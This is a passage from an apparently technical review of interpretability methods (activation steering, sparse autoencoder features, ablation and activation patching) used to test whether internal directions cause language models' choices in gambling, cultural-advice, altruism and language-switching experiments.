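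The direction that did change the choice is an average of raw activation vectors, not a combination of SAE features. It may be spread over thousands of features and may include parts of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the result doesn't show that any of the probe's 200 features is causal. A direct test would be to encode the bold and cautious rounds with the SAE, multiply each feature's decoder direction by the difference in its average value between the two sets of rounds, and steer with the sum. If that also failed, the SAE would probably have lost the information that changes the bet, whereas success would mean that the earlier failure came from the probe's weights.

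The choice of layers could also have inflated the effect, because the researchers kept the six-layer window in which steering moved the bet most. On Llama, they compared four windows with 150 decisions per dose, then measured the reported effect in a separate run. They call that run a fresh sample but don't say that it used different games. On Gemma, they scanned all 42 layers and mention no separate run, so the slope of 0.046 is probably somewhat too high. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because multiplying the p-value for removal by 37, the number of possible six-layer windows in 42 layers, still gives about 0.00001.

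The removal test has a different weakness, because projection also deletes any part of the component that is the same in every round. Suppose the component averages 11 in bold rounds and 9 in cautious ones. Projection sets both to zero, a shift several times larger than the difference between them. The model might then bet less because its activations have moved outside their usual range. The paper doesn't report the component's average, so this remains possible. On Gemma, removing half of the component lowered the share staked to 0.026, as much as removing all of it did. On Llama, removing half had about half the effect of removing all of it. Setting the component to its overall average in every round would test whether the differences between rounds matter.

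Outside the slot machine, the results are mixed. On Llama, directions built in the same way for the investment game and the mystery wheel shifted the model's choices the wrong way in their own games. On Gemma, Lee and colleagues added directions from one game while the model played another. They had predicted the sign of each effect from the angle between the directions, and seven of the ten predictions were correct, one short of the pass mark they had set. The three misses were all on the mystery wheel, where Gemma already spun in 82% of rounds and had little room to spin more.

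A correct prediction did not always mean that risk-taking carried over from one game to another. As predicted, the direction that makes Gemma bet more on the slot machine made it choose the risky gambles less often in the investment game. This suggests that betting more and choosing a riskier option are at least partly opposed inside Gemma, rather than both reflecting a general appetite for risk.

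The prompt also changed the effect of the same dose. On one set of game situations, each unit of dose raised the share Gemma staked by 0.036 under a plain prompt, 0.047 with the goal-setting instruction and 0.022 with an instruction to maximise its final balance. The effect was also larger after a loss than after a win. A slope measured under one prompt therefore does not reliably predict the direction's effect under another.

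### Equal accuracy, different effects

Yap reports a similar gap between two sparse probes that used the same SAE at layer 21. One predicted eagerness to use tools, and the other predicted "risk calibration", which covers trying new approaches, going beyond the request and tolerating uncertainty. Their R² values were 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk, and their directions were almost perpendicular. Steering with the tool-use direction increased tool calls, excluding questions to the user, by up to 0.63 standard deviations. Steering with the risk direction never increased them, and Yap describes that direction as predictive but causally inert.

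The contrast is not clear-cut, partly because neither probe decoded a choice. Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it, and trained the probes to tell them apart. A high R² therefore shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. Similarly, a probe can tell a cautious instruction from a reckless one without predicting the next bet.

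The risk direction also changed the model's behavior. At a dose of 2, it raised the share of tasks in which the model asked the user nothing by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for the autonomy direction. In the results Yap highlights for the risk direction, the model called no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. The persistence direction also raised the share of tasks without questions by 1.29 standard deviations, so both directions may simply disrupt the model enough to stop it calling tools. The paper reports no tests with random directions of equal length, which would show whether any large vector has this effect.

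The tool-use direction also worked less neatly than the summary suggests. At a dose of 2, the share of tasks without any tool call rose to 58%. At a dose of 3, the average number of tool calls other than questions reached 4.00 per task, but the effect size was only 0.39 standard deviations. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 calls, so a few tasks with dozens of web searches probably account for most of the rise. With 50 tasks per condition, the 95% interval for the effect size runs from about 0 to 0.8. The study shows that two probes with equal accuracy can yield vectors with different effects, but it is weaker evidence that one probe found a cause of the choice and the other only a correlate.

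### A feature that predicts resistance

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) give a better-controlled example in *The Culture Within*, with probes that predict what the model will do. They asked language models for advice on social situations in 75 countries and included a false statement about local custom. A prompt might say that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them, when the documented custom is to wait. The model "resists" if its advice follows the documented custom anyway.

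In Qwen-3.5-27B, the most predictive single SAE feature, read before the model began its answer, had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 34 onwards. A probe on the full activation vector reached 0.91 to 0.92. At layer 34, the feature was active in 89% of the cases where the model went on to resist and 37% of the others. It was also active more often when the model was about to depart from a true statement, so it seems to track disagreement with the prompt rather than falsehood.

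The researchers then set the feature to zero, or to a high value from its normal range, at every token after the user's message. They did the same with a feature that was active when the model followed the false statement, and with a random feature from the same layer.

| Change during the answer | Answers that resist | Difference from the same change to a random feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | – |
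| Resistance feature off | 46.2% | +0.2 points |
| Resistance feature on | 49.5% | +3.5 points |
| Resistance feature on, tripled | 49.5% | +4.8 points |
| Following feature off | 47.8% | +1.8 points |
| Following feature on | 46.5% | +0.5 points |

(Based on 200 questions.)

The 95% interval for the 3.5-point rise starts at zero. With the value tripled, the interval for the difference between the resistance feature and the random feature excludes zero, but only because the random feature lowered resistance. The rate with the resistance feature stayed at 49.5%. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they did affect the model's output.

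A larger intervention changed the model's choices. Arif and colleagues replaced the activation vectors at the false statement's tokens with the average vector of the scenario text. Doing this just after layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, while doing it after layer 36 raised it by only 7.5 points.

They conclude that many directions carry the response by the later layers and that the single feature only reflects it. Later layers may also have overridden the change to one feature at layer 34 by retrieving information from the statement again. Erasing the statement after layer 32 still removed 64% of its effect on the model's preference between two answers, so later layers were still using those tokens. Steering a group of features over several layers would help distinguish these explanations.

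### Choosing features for what they do to the output

Researchers often choose which features to steer by looking at the texts that activate them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this method selects the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They score each feature for both roles, and few score highly on both.

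A feature's output score measures how much strengthening the feature promotes the words its decoder direction points to. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to the performance of methods that learn from labelled examples.

For a bet-or-stop decision, the researcher could add a little of each candidate feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and measure the change in the model's score for "bet" minus its score for "stop". Because this selects features by their effect, the researcher has to measure the final effect on games that weren't used to select them. A selected feature may only make the word "bet" more likely, so it would help to check that it still changes the choice when the model has to answer with "1" or "2".

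### Swapping values between two runs

Steering leaves the researcher to decide how much of a direction to add. Activation patching avoids this by using values that the model itself produced on another prompt:

1. Run the model on a prompt that leads to one choice, and record the activations.
2. Run it on a matched prompt that leads to the other choice.
3. At the chosen layers and tokens of the second run, replace the chosen values with those from the first, and let the rest of the model continue.
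4. Compare the new choice with the choices in the two unmodified runs.

To patch only some features, researchers change the vector by the difference in their values:

x′ = x + Σ (z_f from the first run − z_f) · d_f

The sum runs over the patched features, and the rest of the vector stays as it was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B in the Dictator Game, where a player divides a sum of money with a stranger. Two prompts differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away an average of 49.1% with "generous", 22.1% with "selfish" and 46.4% with neither word.

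To find candidate features, they subtracted the activation vector of the selfish prompt from that of the generous one. They scored each feature by the dot product of its decoder direction with this difference. A feature had to score highly, and with the same sign, on the original pair of prompts and on eight variants with different sums or wordings. They kept the top 2,048, about 0.02% of the features in all 32 layers.

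They also recorded which of these features were active on standard test questions. Of the features, 327 were relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and 328 on questions about multi-step reasoning. The remaining 1,393 were in between or rarely active on either kind.

Patching the 655 features in the two groups shifted the amounts given almost as much as patching all 2,048, while patching the other 1,393 had little effect. Nearly all of the effect came from the reasoning group. Under the generous prompt, giving these features their values from the selfish prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the prompts. Patching the other group lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equal number of random features from the remaining 1,393 lowered it by 0.6.

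This is good evidence that a small share of the dictionary can carry much of the difference between two choices. The evidence that the reasoning group is special is weaker. The selection score ignores how much a feature's value changes between the prompts, so some of the 2,048 features may have nearly the same value in both, and swapping those would change almost nothing. The random set had the same number of features but was not matched for how much swapping them changed the activation vector. The test also used the original pair of prompts, which had helped select the features, though requiring eight other pairs to agree makes it less likely that the features fit only that pair.

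However, the two prompts differ by only one word, so patching features from the generous run into the selfish run is partly equivalent to replacing "selfish" with "generous" halfway through the model. This identifies a route by which the instruction affects the gift, but not what determines the gift when the prompt has no such word.

Zhang and colleagues steered the model on the neutral prompt. They multiplied each of the 655 features' decoder directions by the difference in that feature's value between the two prompts, then summed the results at each layer to get a steering vector. Positive doses of these vectors moved the gifts towards an equal split, and negative doses moved them towards zero. The same vectors worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where an investor decides how much to send to another player, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with a dose of 1 and fell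 to 2.8% with a dose of −1.

These vectors use differences in feature values, whereas the gambling study's sparse readout used probe weights. That may help explain why sparse features could steer Llama here but not in the gambling study, although an explicit persona is also an easier contrast than bold and cautious bets under similar prompts.

In each of these games, the more generous or fair-minded response was also the larger number. In the Ultimatum Game, steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept, which is hardly generous to the person making the offer. A vector that pushed answers towards an even split, or just towards larger numbers, might produce much the same results. The researchers checked this by steering the model on three short arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one right answer, and the model may favour that answer too strongly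 for moderate steering to change it. A more informative test would ask the model how much money it would keep, because the generous answer would then be the smaller number.

Lee and colleagues also tried patching, with a negative result. They ran Gemma with and without the goal-setting instruction, which raises the average share staked from 0.051 to 0.216. They then copied the output of layer 22 from the run with the instruction into the run without it. Patching only the last token gave an average of 0.068. Patching all positions gave 0.081, which closed 18% of the gap, but with 50 decisions they could not distinguish this rise from chance.

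The second figure is surprising. If the patch had reproduced every vector at layer 22, the later layers would have received exactly the input they get under the goal-setting instruction, and the first word of the reply should have been the same. But the two prompts differ by a whole sentence, so their tokens don't line up one to one. The first 22 layers can also attend to the original prompt while the model writes its reply. Either problem could hide a real effect, so matched prompts of equal length are much safer for patching.

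### When the model doesn't need the direction

A successful steering experiment shows that the later layers respond to a direction when a researcher adds it, but not that the model uses that direction in ordinary decisions. For example, a researcher can raise the odds of "bet" by adding a positive multiple of u_bet − u_stop, the difference between the output weights for the two words, at the final layer. This works however the model reached its decision, and it would work equally well on a prompt about the weather if those were the two permitted answers.

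*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses a model's internal activations to study its choice of which language to write in. The main model was Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. At each layer, Srivastav used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which activation vectors varied across 20,000 pairs of sentences. The language axis was the direction that best separated the two languages. Like the effective direction in the gambling study, it is a direction in the raw activations, not an SAE feature.

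One unit of dose is the average distance between the two languages along the axis. At layer 18, a dose of 5 made replies to English prompts 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Steering in the other direction reduced the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors reduced it only to 86.6%.

The last layer was the most sensitive to steering, but steering there often produced endless repetition. Because such broken text sometimes scored high, Srivastav tracked repetition as well as the share of Chinese. The best results on English prompts came from layers 17 to 23. The effective layers varied by language pair, and for English to Spanish they were 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors also caused some switching in the late layers, so the language axis had less of an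 advantage there.

Srivastav also removed the axis by setting the component along it to its overall average. On Chinese prompts, the replies stayed 89% Chinese when this was done in the early or middle layers, even though steering in the middle layers could turn them into English. Only removal at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share of Chinese to 17.6%. At that depth the activation vector is about to be converted into word scores, so the change may act on the words more than on an earlier decision about language.

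Adding this direction in the middle layers can switch the language, but the model can still choose the language without it. Other directions may carry the same information, or later layers may recover it from the prompt. Srivastav suggests the first explanation, which would be another case of redundancy. A strong added signal can still outweigh the other copies of this information.

The size of the dose also matters. Several of the clean switches needed a dose of 2 or 3, which moves the activation vector two or three times as far along the axis as an actual change of language would. Lee and colleagues measured their doses against the length of the activation vector instead, and they don't report how far apart bold and cautious rounds lie on that scale. Gemma's bets might respond to a shift of the size that occurs in ordinary play, or only to a much larger one. Repeating the experiment at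 doses between −1 and 1, where 1 is the natural difference between bold and cautious rounds, would show which.
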